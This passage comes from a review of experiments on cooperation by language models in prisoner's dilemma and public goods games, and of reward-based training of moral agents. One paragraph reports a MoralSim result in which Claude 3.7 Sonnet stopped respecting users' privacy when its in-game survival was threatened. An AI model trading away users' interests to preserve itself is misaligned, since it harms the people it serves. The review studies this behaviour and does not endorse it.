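The overall rates pool ten games, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, although Affonso sometimes labels them as prisoner's dilemma results. In one of those four, a lone defector earns 7 points, so two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 points each, more than two who always cooperate. For the standard version alone, Affonso reports that Anthropic's more capable models cooperated much less with an opponent that always defects, but cooperated in every round with one that always cooperates. They therefore passed up extra points in the last round, when defecting carried no risk of retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated and then defected at the end, which is the best strategy against tit-for-tat when the number of rounds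 is known. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not be applying backward induction.

Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's "Mini" models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. It rose with each generation of Google's "Flash" models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither trend holds for the companies' larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

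Affonso calls the provider the dominant predictor of cooperation but did not formally test this, and cooperation rates vary almost as much within OpenAI and within Google as across all 25 models. Other studies also suggest that the provider is a poor predictor. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of Gao and Raffo's colour-label experiment, but the Qwen model in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) contributed nothing in a group game where Claude always contributed.

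The opponents also differed between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time, about 30 percentage points less than Anthropic's more capable models. But its opponents had cooperated in only 50 per cent of the preceding rounds, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.6's opponents. If Haiku had kept its own response rates but faced Opus's mix of opponent moves, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time after the first round, rather than 37 per cent, which would close almost half of the gap. The size of the true gap is unclear, because many opponents reward cooperation and so the models partly caused the difference in their opponents' moves.

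### Tournaments against classical strategies

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) varied how long a game was likely to last. The tournament began with two copies each of two models and ten classical strategies, and every agent played every other agent. Strategies that scored well then gained copies at the expense of the others, and the tournament continued for five phases. The prompt gave the chance that the game would end after each round and asked for reasons before the move. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent.

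| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.1 | 80.9 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| 25% | 47.3 | 80.2 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| 75% | not run | not run | 2.2 | 95.7 |

One-sided defection earned 5 points, so the two-thirds threshold for cooperating with tit-for-tat applies. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly cooperated when the chance of continuing was above this threshold and almost always defected when it was below. In the shortest games, it grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 agents, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as it went on, so small differences between the rates mean little, but the contrast in the shortest games is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

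In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies and report that the models matched or outperformed the best of them. They also switched an opponent's strategy midway through a game to measure how quickly players adapted. The best-performing model took an average of 3.7 rounds, compared with 5.4 for ten human players.

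These adaptation figures deserve little weight. The text contradicts itself on whether the models adapted faster or more slowly than people, and it doesn't name the models. The reported payoffs are also impossible if they are points per round. Against fixed opponents, the human players cooperated 78.5 per cent of the time, so they could have averaged at most 3.43 points, but their reported payoff is 4.12.

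### Free-riding in public goods games

The claim that reasoning models cooperate less is based largely on public goods games, which extend the dilemma to groups. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven agents share one pool, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its contributor. An agent therefore earns more by keeping its tokens, but the group earns most when everyone contributes everything. Agents could also choose a pool whose members could reward and punish each other.

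Four standard models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's early reasoning models contributed much less, with o1-mini averaging 5.4 tokens and free-riding 69 per cent of the time, and o1-preview averaging 9.2 tokens and free-riding 51 per cent.

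However, in the one comparison within a single model, o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Free-riding showed no steady trend, at 7, 0 and 30 per cent respectively. More reasoning therefore doesn't always reduce contributions, and the gap between the o1 models and the standard models may come from other differences in their training.

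Some reasoning models also withhold help when they would lose nothing by giving it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining positions in a task with no market or money. GPT-4.1-mini rarely wrote this way but still did badly, because it lacked the skill to do the task. Poor group results are therefore not enough to show that a model is selfish.

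### Does reasoning reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four pairs of standard and reasoning models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with 100 trials per model. Affonso later tested three such pairs in repeated games. The table gives the cooperation rates from both studies in per cent, with Affonso's pooled over the same ten games as before.

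| Standard model | Reasoning counterpart | Game | Standard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | Single round | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Single round | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Single round | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Same model, extended thinking on | Single round | 100 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Same model, thinking on | Ten repeated games | 39.8 | 39.3 |
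| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same model, thinking on | Ten repeated games | 28.5 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Ten repeated games | 31.0 | 36.6 |

Only two of the seven pairs show a large drop in cooperation, both in single-round games, where correct reasoning about one's own payoff leads to defection. The repeated-game pairs show no such drop, but they are a weak test because the standard models could also write out reasons before choosing.

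Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason step by step. In a single-round public goods game, its cooperation fell from 96 per cent with no intermediate steps to 33 per cent with fifteen. Differences in training cannot explain this drop, because the model was the same throughout. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found that cooperation dropped when they asked larger models to reason. But GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Such a step gives the model a goal, so GPT-4o's drop may not come from reasoning alone.

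In repeated public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. The prompt told the agents only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would be repeated, so the o1 agents had less reason to build up cooperation than in an openly repeated game.

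Newer models also defect in a single round. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models. Eight of them, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, defected essentially every time, and the exception was GPT-4o. When the researchers told each model how similar its decisions were to its opponent's, six of the eight switched to full cooperation at a similarity score between 60 and 80 per cent. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff. Cooperating has a higher expected payoff if a similar opponent is likely to make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting even at 100 per cent similarity because it treated the opponent's choice as independent of its own.

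Evidence from long games with recent reasoning models is scarcer. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20-round games against scripted opponents. Generous opponents rewarded every cooperation and forgave some defections. Extortionate opponents cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while earning more themselves. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated more with the generous opponents. The reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 based their play mainly on the opponent's strategy and stated reputation. In the last round, some of them kept cooperating and others consistently defected.

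De Melo and colleagues also included a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the opponent does. The reasoning models cooperated almost uniformly in it, but the older models did not. Some of the older models' defections may therefore come from misunderstanding the payoffs, and better reasoning can increase cooperation when cooperating earns more. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups also differ in data, size and training, so the contrast can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

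### When the paying move is unethical

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoralSim, a test in which the more profitable move is morally wrong. In one prisoner's dilemma story, two companies decide whether to train their language models on private user data. If only one does, it wins 75 per cent of new users. If both do, the resulting scandal shrinks the market. In the other two stories, business partners can break a contract by misreporting their earnings, and manufacturers can sell a cheaper but environmentally harmful cleaner. A neutral version had no moral story.

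Nine models played an opponent that always cooperated or always defected. Neither opponent reacted to the model's moves, so defecting always earned more, although the models weren't told this. In half the conditions, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell below a survival threshold. The table gives average cooperation in per cent, calculated from the results for each condition. For the public goods game, it shows the average share contributed.

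| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, neutral | Prisoner's dilemma, moral | Public goods, neutral | Public goods, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 57 | 32 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 50 | 32 | 86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 | 38 | 47 | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16 | 24 | 24 | 73 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 33 | 16 | 7 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 5 | 34 | 55 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
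| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

Backmann and colleagues report that, averaged over the two games, every model cooperated more with a moral story. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, o3-mini's cooperation fell by half, though its rate without a story is uncertain because it depends on a few runs in which the model cooperated throughout. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma with or without a story, which fits the claim that reasoning models are less cooperative. But DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested without reasoning, also cooperated little.

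A threat to survival could outweigh the moral story almost completely. In the privacy story with a cooperative opponent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet respected users' privacy in every round when its survival was not at risk, but in only 1.7 per cent of rounds when it was.

Backmann and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts changed cooperation by only 1.8 percentage points on average, but they tested only two models in two conditions. In three of the four combinations, the model had originally cooperated either 100 per cent or 1.7 per cent of the time, and small changes in wording rarely alter choices that are already so one-sided. The result therefore may not conflict with the large wording effects in other experiments.

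### How to isolate the effect of general training

The same model can cooperate often in one study and rarely in another. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 single rounds in Li and Shirado's study, chose more or less at random in Kundu and colleagues' study, and cooperated 8 per cent of the time in MoralSim's neutral prisoner's dilemma. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), which tested it without reasoning, but 19.9 per cent of the time across Affonso's ten games. The amount of history in the prompt can make as large a difference. In *The Memory Curse*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 per cent when it saw 80.

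A better experiment would follow one base model through its general training. Researchers would save a copy after the initial training on text, after training on example answers, after reinforcement learning from human preferences, and after training to reason. Every copy would get the same prompts, histories and fixed opponents, with neutral labels and several payoff matrices. Since a base model often ignores formatting instructions, the researchers would compare the probabilities of the action labels as well as the written answers. They would also test the last copy with reasoning switched on and off, to separate the effect of reasoning before a move from the effect of having been trained to reason.

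Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared one base model with its instruction-trained version, which covers only two training stages of one model. Repeating each stage with different random seeds would show whether a change in cooperation comes from the training method or from chance. Few researchers outside the companies could do this for the strongest models of late 2026, because companies rarely release model versions from between training stages.

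## Training with a reward after each round: selfish, rule-based and collective rewards

Training on the game itself is easier to study than general training, because researchers can start every run from the same model and change only the reward. Tennant and colleagues did this with the same prompt and four different rewards: the agent's own payoff, a penalty for breaking a rule, both players' combined payoff, and the agent's own payoff together with the rule-breaking penalty.

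The payoffs determine which move each reward favours in a single round, so we can predict what the agents would have learned if training counted only that round. Most of the results match these predictions. For example, the selfish agents learned to defect against tit-for-tat, which is informative because a selfish player who cares about later rounds would cooperate with it.

### The four rewards

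Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already given moral rewards to simpler learning agents that did not use language. Each reward simplifies a theory from moral philosophy. In deontological ethics, the morality of an action depends on whether it follows a rule, which here is not to defect against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. In utilitarianism, it depends on the action's consequences for everyone's welfare, measured here as the sum of both players' payoffs.

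| Reward | What a legal move earns |
|---|---|
| Game | The agent's payoff |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | The agent's payoff plus the opponent's payoff |
| Game plus deontological | The agent's payoff, minus 3 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round |

An answer that was not exactly one of the two labels earned −6 under every reward.

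The deontological penalty depends on the opponent's previous move, which the prompt reveals, while the payoffs depend on the opponent's current move, which the agent doesn't know when it chooses. The trainer needs both players' payoffs to calculate the utilitarian reward, but only a record of the opponent's last move to calculate the deontological one. Tennant and colleagues therefore consider the deontological rule easier to apply when an agent can observe only its own situation.

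### Best play in a single round

With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, cooperating earns the agent 1 point less than defecting and the opponent 3 points more, whatever the opponent does. The opponent gets 3 points instead of 0 if it cooperates, and 4 instead of 1 if it defects.

The next table gives the reward for cooperating minus the reward for defecting. A positive number favours cooperation.

| Reward | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Best play for one round |
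|---|---|---|---|
| Game | −1 | −1 | Always defect |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 | Cooperate after cooperation, either move after defection |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 | Always cooperate |
| Game plus deontological | +2 | −1 | Copy the opponent's last move |

Under the game reward, the agent gains 1 point by defecting, and the history makes no difference.

The utilitarian reward is 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the opponent does, so the agent has no reason to consider the opponent's past behaviour. It should keep cooperating even with an opponent that always defects. The agent then gets 0 points a round and the opponent gets 4, which is still more in total than the 2 points from mutual defection.

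This depends on the payoff matrix. With the matrix from Affonso's comparison that gives a lone defector 7 points, defecting against a cooperator would earn a higher utilitarian reward than cooperating.

The deontological reward penalizes defection after the opponent has cooperated. After the opponent has defected, both moves earn 0, so an agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat both satisfy the rule.

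Adding the game payoff removes this freedom. If the opponent has just defected, the agent gains 1 point by defecting and incurs no penalty. If the opponent has just cooperated, defecting still gains 1 point but incurs a 3-point penalty, so cooperating is better by 2 points. The best strategy is therefore tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. This holds for any penalty above 1 point. With a penalty below 1 point, the agent would do best to defect every time.

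### When a selfish player should cooperate

All of these predictions assume that the agent counts only the current round. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating loses the agent 1 point now but gains it 3 points in the next round, because the opponent will then cooperate. If the next round counts γ times as much as the current one, cooperating is better when 3γ is greater than 1, that is, when γ exceeds one third. Comparing the totals for whole games gives the same threshold.

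Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats finding the best response to tit-for-tat as a decision problem with two states, one where tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move, so each move the agent makes determines the next state. This leaves no strategic uncertainty, so ordinary single-agent methods can find the best play.

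Garrido-Merchán analyzes a payoff matrix where a player who defects alone gets 5 points. With these payoffs, steady cooperation beats steady defection when γ is above one half, but it beats alternating between the two moves only when γ is above two thirds. At a γ of 0.6, the best response is to alternate.

The matrix Tennant and colleagues used has no such middle range, because both thresholds are one third. When γ is above one third, the agent should cooperate in both states, even after mutual defection. If γ is 0.9 and both players defected in the last round, continuing to defect earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 points. Returning to cooperation earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round, for a discounted total of 27.

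A selfish reward can lead to steady cooperation or steady defection, depending on how much weight training gives to later rounds. Garrido-Merchán warns that researchers often overlook this. If agents defect below the threshold and cooperate above it, the difference comes from the discount factor and is little evidence about the learning algorithm.

### How Tennant and colleagues trained the agents

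Tennant and colleagues used PPO to train an agent, the small 2024 model Gemma2-2b-it, for 1,000 episodes. Each episode began with a random pair of previous moves in the prompt, followed by five rounds against tit-for-tat, so a full run contained 5,000 rounds. After every round, the software recorded the agent's reward and put the new moves into the next prompt. At the end of each episode, PPO updated the agent on its five rounds. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results.

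Five rounds is a small batch for PPO. The training library's default is 128, but a larger batch would have exceeded the memory of the single graphics processor. With so few rounds in a batch, chance has a large influence on each update.

Before training, the model almost never answered this prompt with a legal label, so the agents had to learn the answer format and the choice of move together. Tennant and colleagues also instructed the untrained model to follow the deontological rule or the utilitarian goal, but it produced legal labels just as rarely. The experiment therefore provides no cooperation rate from before training, and no comparison between rewarding a moral value and asking for it in the prompt.

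The penalty for illegal answers was large compared with the differences between legal moves. Under the game reward, defecting instead of cooperating gained 1 point, while an illegal answer earned at least 6 points less than any legal one. Early in training, most of the variation in reward would have come from whether answers were legal. Tennant and colleagues also tried penalties of 15 and 100. Since they rescaled the rewards to a standard range, a larger penalty would have shrunk the difference between cooperating and defecting further.

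Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested many other settings before choosing the final ones, including payoffs from 0 to 100 and labels such as A and B, X and Y, digits and random strings. The slides for their conference talk also list GPT2-small, a much older and smaller model. The labels action1 and action2 produced the most stable training and the most consistent behaviour across runs. Choosing them for this reason was sensible, but it probably makes the published runs more consistent than runs with other labels would be. Excluding early runs that never produced a legal label has a similar effect.

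Larger models may respond differently. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained models with 8 to 27 billion parameters using moral rewards. This training made the largest model's behaviour steadier under role-play instructions but lowered its score on an ethics test by about 11 percentage points. The training game may also matter. In *Pedagogical Games*, the benefits carried over to unrelated tasks when models were trained on public goods games, but not when they were trained on two-player games of reciprocity.

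### Selfish agents learned to defect against tit-for-tat

Tennant and colleagues report their training results mainly as learning curves, with few exact rates. Agents trained with the game reward learned to defect. When the researchers reversed the labels so that action2 meant cooperating, the agents cooperated slightly more at first but again ended up defecting nearly 100 per cent of the time. A preference for one label therefore can't explain the result.

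Defection is the best play for a single round, but even in a five-round episode, an agent that valued every round equally would do best to cooperate four times and then defect. The Nash equilibrium that Tennant and colleagues cite can therefore explain the result only if the agents gave little weight to future rounds.

Training probably made the agents shortsighted by crediting each move only with the reward from the same round. The documentation of the training library, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, supports this, although it covers a slightly earlier version than the one used in the experiment. The library takes one score for each pair of prompt and answer. Its discount factor, set to 1 by default, applies to the tokens within an answer. Each answer in the experiment was a two-token label, so the discount factor linked those two tokens and did not link one round to the next.

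The training would then treat the five rounds of an episode as five separate answers. The reward formulas have no term that adds later payoffs to the scores of earlier moves, so a move's score would not reflect its effect on later rounds. Cooperating would still lead to a higher payoff in the next round, but the training would credit that payoff to the next move.

This is an inference, because the published description leaves out how the code assigned credit across rounds. The agents could also have settled on defection before trying cooperation often enough to discover its later benefits. The request for the highest possible score may have encouraged defection too, if the model took it to mean the score in the current round. Training the same agents on the sum of their payoffs over the episode would help separate these explanations.

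If the inference is right, the experiment shows that a selfish reward teaches shortsighted agents to defect against an opponent that reciprocates, but the result may not apply to selfish agents in general.

### The effect of starting from random moves

Each episode began with random last moves, which affected how often an agent cooperated during training. The figures below are predictions, not measurements, of how an agent with each strategy would fare over five rounds. They assume that the four possible pairs of last moves are equally likely, that every answer is legal, and that tit-for-tat starts by copying the agent's last move in the prompt.

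| Agent's strategy | Reward that favours it | Cooperation rate (%) | Agent's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Game | 0 | 1.3 |
| Copy the opponent's last move | Game plus deontological | 50 | 2.0 |
| Cooperate after cooperation, toss a coin after defection | Deontological | 84 | 2.4 |
| Always cooperate | Utilitarian | 100 | 2.7 |

The agent that maximises its own payoff in each round collects the fewest points over the episode. It gains a point with every defection, but from the second round on its opponent defects in return. The agent that always cooperates collects more than twice as many points, although its reward counts its own score only as part of the two players' total.

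### Utilitarian agents learned to cooperate

The utilitarian agents learned mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat, as predicted. In later tests, they cooperated almost regardless of the opponent's last move. Cooperating was better by 2 points after either move, so even an agent that could use the history perfectly would have learned to ignore it. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the prisoner's dilemma may have biased these agents towards cooperation, or that they may have been unable to take the previous move into account, but the second explanation isn't necessary.

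For the same reason, this result doesn't show whether the agents learned to maximise the total or just to choose the cooperative label. Both would produce the same moves throughout training. To distinguish them, researchers need a game in which the highest total requires defection. An agent that had learned to maximise the total would then switch to defecting.

Tennant and colleagues observed that the utilitarian agents learned more slowly than the others. The prompt's instruction to get the highest possible score may have contributed, because it conflicts with giving up a point to help the opponent. But the deontological agents learned quickly with the same prompt, so this conflict can't be the whole explanation. The size of the reward differences may also matter. Deontological agents lost 3 points for breaking their rule, half as many as for an illegal answer, whereas utilitarian agents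 lost 2 points for choosing the wrong move and at least 8 for an illegal answer.

### Deontological agents cooperated more than the rule required

The deontological agents soon learned to almost never defect against a cooperator. They also came to prefer cooperation in general, though the reward didn't require this, since both moves earned 0 after an opponent's defection.

Some of this extra cooperation could come from playing against tit-for-tat. An agent with no preference where the rule doesn't apply would always cooperate after the opponent cooperates and toss a coin after the opponent defects. It would still cooperate in 84 per cent of rounds, because once it cooperates twice in a row, both players cooperate from then on. The overall cooperation rate in training can therefore suggest a general preference for cooperation even if the agent has none.

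A real preference could also have developed as a side effect. The model uses the same weights after cooperation and after defection, so training that makes the cooperative label more probable after cooperation may also make it more probable after defection. The penalty for illegal answers could strengthen this effect, because after a defection, training favours either label over an illegal answer and more often reinforces the label that the agent already produces more often.

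Tests after training suggest that the deontological agents had not learned a stable preference for cooperation. When Tennant and colleagues introduced new labels and an opponent that played at random, the agents still almost never defected after the opponent cooperated, which was the behaviour the reward had specified. But they mostly defected after the opponent defected, so the cooperation they had shown in that situation during training did not carry over.

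### Did the combined reward produce tit-for-tat?

The agents trained with the game-plus-deontological reward cooperated and defected about equally often, but avoided defecting against a cooperator. In their slides, Tennant and colleagues call this a "50%-50%" strategy. An agent playing strict tit-for-tat would produce the same rate, though the phrase suggests one that chooses at random.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate for the whole episode if both last moves were cooperative, defect throughout if both were defections, and otherwise take turns defecting. If all starting pairs are equally likely, each player cooperates exactly half the time on average. Neither player ever defects after the other has cooperated. This matches both parts of the reported result.

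The match is encouraging but not conclusive, because the reported behaviour is an average over five runs. The average would also be close to one half if some agents always cooperated and about as many always defected. An agent that always defects breaks the rule only when its opponent's last move was cooperative, and tit-for-tat would soon stop cooperating with it. Under the same assumptions as before, this would happen in one round out of five, so if half the agents always defected, violations would make up only a tenth of all rounds. To rule this out, we would need the cooperation rate after each kind of history for each run.

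If the agents did learn tit-for-tat, they learned it without considering future rounds. The 3-point penalty gives a shortsighted agent an immediate reason not to exploit a cooperator, and it happens to equal what an agent loses when tit-for-tat retaliates in the next round. However, the penalty doesn't apply after the opponent defects, while tit-for-tat retaliates against every defection. A patient selfish player would therefore return to cooperation after mutual defection, but an agent with the combined reward would not.

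### Other opponents and a second learning model

Tennant and colleagues also trained agents against opponents that always cooperate, always defect or play at random. They plotted the learning curves but gave no rates and did not discuss the results. None of these opponents reacts to the agent's moves, so defecting earns the agent the most points however much it values later rounds. If a selfish agent learned to defect against them, that would not show whether its training counted later rounds. Among the fixed opponents in the experiment, only tit-for-tat can show this.

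The opponent also determines how much an agent can learn about the deontological rule. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the rule applies in almost every round. Against one that always defects, it can apply only in the first round of an episode, and only if the random starting state contains a cooperative last move, which amounts to about a tenth of all rounds. In the other rounds, either move earns 0, so the agent could finish training with little experience of the rule. A random opponent gives the most even experience, because about half of its moves are cooperative whatever the agent does.

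In another set of experiments, two language models learned while playing each other, in episodes of three rounds instead of five. The results for the game and deontological rewards were similar to those against tit-for-tat, but agents with the utilitarian and game-plus-deontological rewards defected slightly more.

Mutual defection under the game reward is easy to explain. If each agent learns only from its current payoff, defection is better whatever the other agent does, even as the other agent keeps changing. Tennant and colleagues describe mutual defection as the most likely equilibrium for learning agents in social dilemmas.

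The utilitarian agents' extra defection departs from the derivation, because cooperating still added 2 points to the total in every round. Incomplete training is a plausible cause. These agents learned slowly even against tit-for-tat, and here they trained for 3,000 rounds instead of 5,000 because the 1,000 episodes were shorter. A second learner also makes the rewards harder to predict, which adds noise to the updates.

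The extra defection under the game-plus-deontological reward could reflect correct learning. An agent that copies its opponent's last move defects more often when its opponent does. While both agents are still learning, each accidental defection can lead to another, and the combined reward gives neither agent a reason to stop defecting. The published results do not separate this effect from slow learning.

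### Switching from a selfish to a moral reward

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral rewards could change agents that had already learned to defect. They trained agents on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. They call this "unlearning", meaning a change in the agents' priorities rather than a loss of knowledge.

Both moral rewards raised cooperation, against tit-for-tat and between two learning models. But cooperation stayed below that of agents trained on the same moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. Tennant and colleagues attribute the gap to the shorter moral training. A fairer comparison would use the purely moral agents after their first 500 episodes. If those agents already cooperated more than the agents that started with selfish training, the selfish training had a lasting effect.

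For the utilitarian reward, incomplete learning is the natural explanation, since the best play is always to cooperate. Agents that have learned to defect rarely try cooperating, so they have few chances to learn that it now earns more. The KL penalty may have helped by pulling the agents back towards the original model, which had never learned to defect in this game. These agents' utilitarian rewards also varied widely. Tennant and colleagues suspect that the change of goal made behaviour unstable because the utilitarian strategy takes longer to learn.

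Even if agents learned the deontological rule completely, those first trained to be selfish could cooperate less than those trained only on the deontological reward. A selfish agent starts by defecting after every history. The new reward penalizes it for defecting after its opponent cooperates, but not for defecting after its opponent defects. If it changes only what the reward requires, it ends up playing tit-for-tat and cooperates in half of the rounds. An agent trained only on the deontological reward has no earlier habit of defecting, so it can easily cooperate much more without following the rule any better.

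The random starting states probably helped the selfish agents learn the rule. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat soon faces only defection, and the rule never applies after a defection. In one continuous game, the agent might never have received the penalty. But every episode began with new random moves, so even an agent that always defected would have seen a cooperative last move in about one round out of five.

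In tests after training, the agents that had switched rewards played much like those trained only on the corresponding moral reward. The change of opponent may explain why the gap narrowed for the deontological agents. Tit-for-tat answers defection with defection, so a small difference in how an agent responds can grow into a large difference in how often it cooperates. The test opponent played at random, so it cooperated with both groups about half the time, regardless of their own moves.

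## Training over whole games against opponents that also learn

If training rewards an agent's moves partly for their effects on later rounds, the agent can learn that defecting now leads to retaliation later. Whether it learns this depends on the opponent. Tit-for-tat retaliates throughout training, but an opponent that is also learning may not retaliate at first, or may stop before the agent has adapted to it.

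Piche and colleagues credited each move with the agent's payoffs from that round to the end of a ten-round game. With their discount factor of 0.9, cooperating with a tit-for-tat opponent earns a higher return than defecting.

### Naive multi-agent training ends in defection

In naive multi-agent training, each agent is trained on its own payoff as if the other agents were a fixed part of the environment. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families this way, using a GRPO-style method with each model playing against its own current version. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's average payoff started above 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection, and gradually fell to that level during training.

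Crediting later rounds was therefore not enough to produce cooperation. The reason is the size of the payoffs. If the opponent is about to cooperate, the agent gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it earns 2 points fewer now by cooperating. If this changes the opponent's next move from defection to cooperation, an agent that cooperates in the next round gains 3 points there, or 2.7 after discounting. If the effect ends there, cooperating earns more overall only when it makes the opponent at least 74 percentage points more likely to cooperate next time. Tit-for-tat reacts this strongly, but against opponents that don't, training favours defection. Since both players are learning, both then defect more, and soon neither has any cooperation to reciprocate.

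*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports the same result with Gemma2-2b-it, the model Tennant and colleagues used. Two agents learned from their total payoffs over 20-round games, and in all five runs each ended up earning 1 point a round.

Garcia Segura and colleagues had to write their own PPO implementation to train over whole games, because the standard one in the library they used treats each answer as a separate task with an immediate reward. Tennant and colleagues used the same library, which is evidence that their selfish agents learned only from the current round.

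### Combined payoffs produce cooperators that defectors exploit

A simple remedy is to reward each agent with the sum of both players' payoffs over the whole game. Piche and colleagues tested this in Trust-and-Split, a game they designed. In each round, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand in rock-paper-scissors and 1 point each to the other. Each player sees only its own hand, so the two exchange messages before simultaneously stating how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they split the coins in proportion to their requests.

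The players earn the most together if they are honest about their hands and the one with the winning hand takes all the coins. Each then averages 50 points a round. Agents trained on the combined payoff averaged 49.9 points each. Agents trained on their own payoff were also honest about their hands, but asked for all the coins and averaged 27.5.

When the two kinds of agent met, the cooperators earned 17.5 points and the defectors 50.6. Compared with what each agent earns when two cooperators meet, the defectors gained less than 1 point and the cooperators lost more than 32. The temptation to defect is therefore much weaker here than in the prisoner's dilemma, but an agent that doesn't retaliate loses heavily.

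These agents had little reason to learn to retaliate. Retaliating lowers the combined payoff in that round, and their training partners shared their goal, so there was no need to deter them. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had found the same weakness in small neural networks playing a negotiation game. Networks trained on the combined payoff did well with each other, but they never learned to retaliate, and selfish networks exploited them.

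### How Advantage Alignment works

Advantage Alignment is a method for training self-interested agents to reciprocate. Duque and colleagues derived it by assuming that the opponent learns to maximise its own return, and that it chooses a move more often the higher the return it expects from that move. An agent can then influence the opponent by changing the return on the opponent's moves. It should treat the opponent well after a move that helped the agent, so that helping brings a higher return, and badly after a harmful move.

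To put this into practice, the method changes the weight that reinforcement learning gives to each move. A positive weight makes the move more probable in future, and a negative weight makes it less probable. The weight of the agent's move in round t is:

A₁(t) + β × γ × A₂(t) × [γ × A₁(t−1) + γ² × A₁(t−2) + …]

- A₁(t) is the agent's advantage in round t, meaning how much more it earned from that round onwards than it did on average in comparable games. Ordinary training uses only this term.
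- A₂(t) is the opponent's advantage in the same round. It is positive if the opponent did better than usual from then on.
- The part in square brackets adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds. The discount factor γ makes recent rounds count more.
- β sets the strength of the added term. If it is zero, only ordinary training remains.

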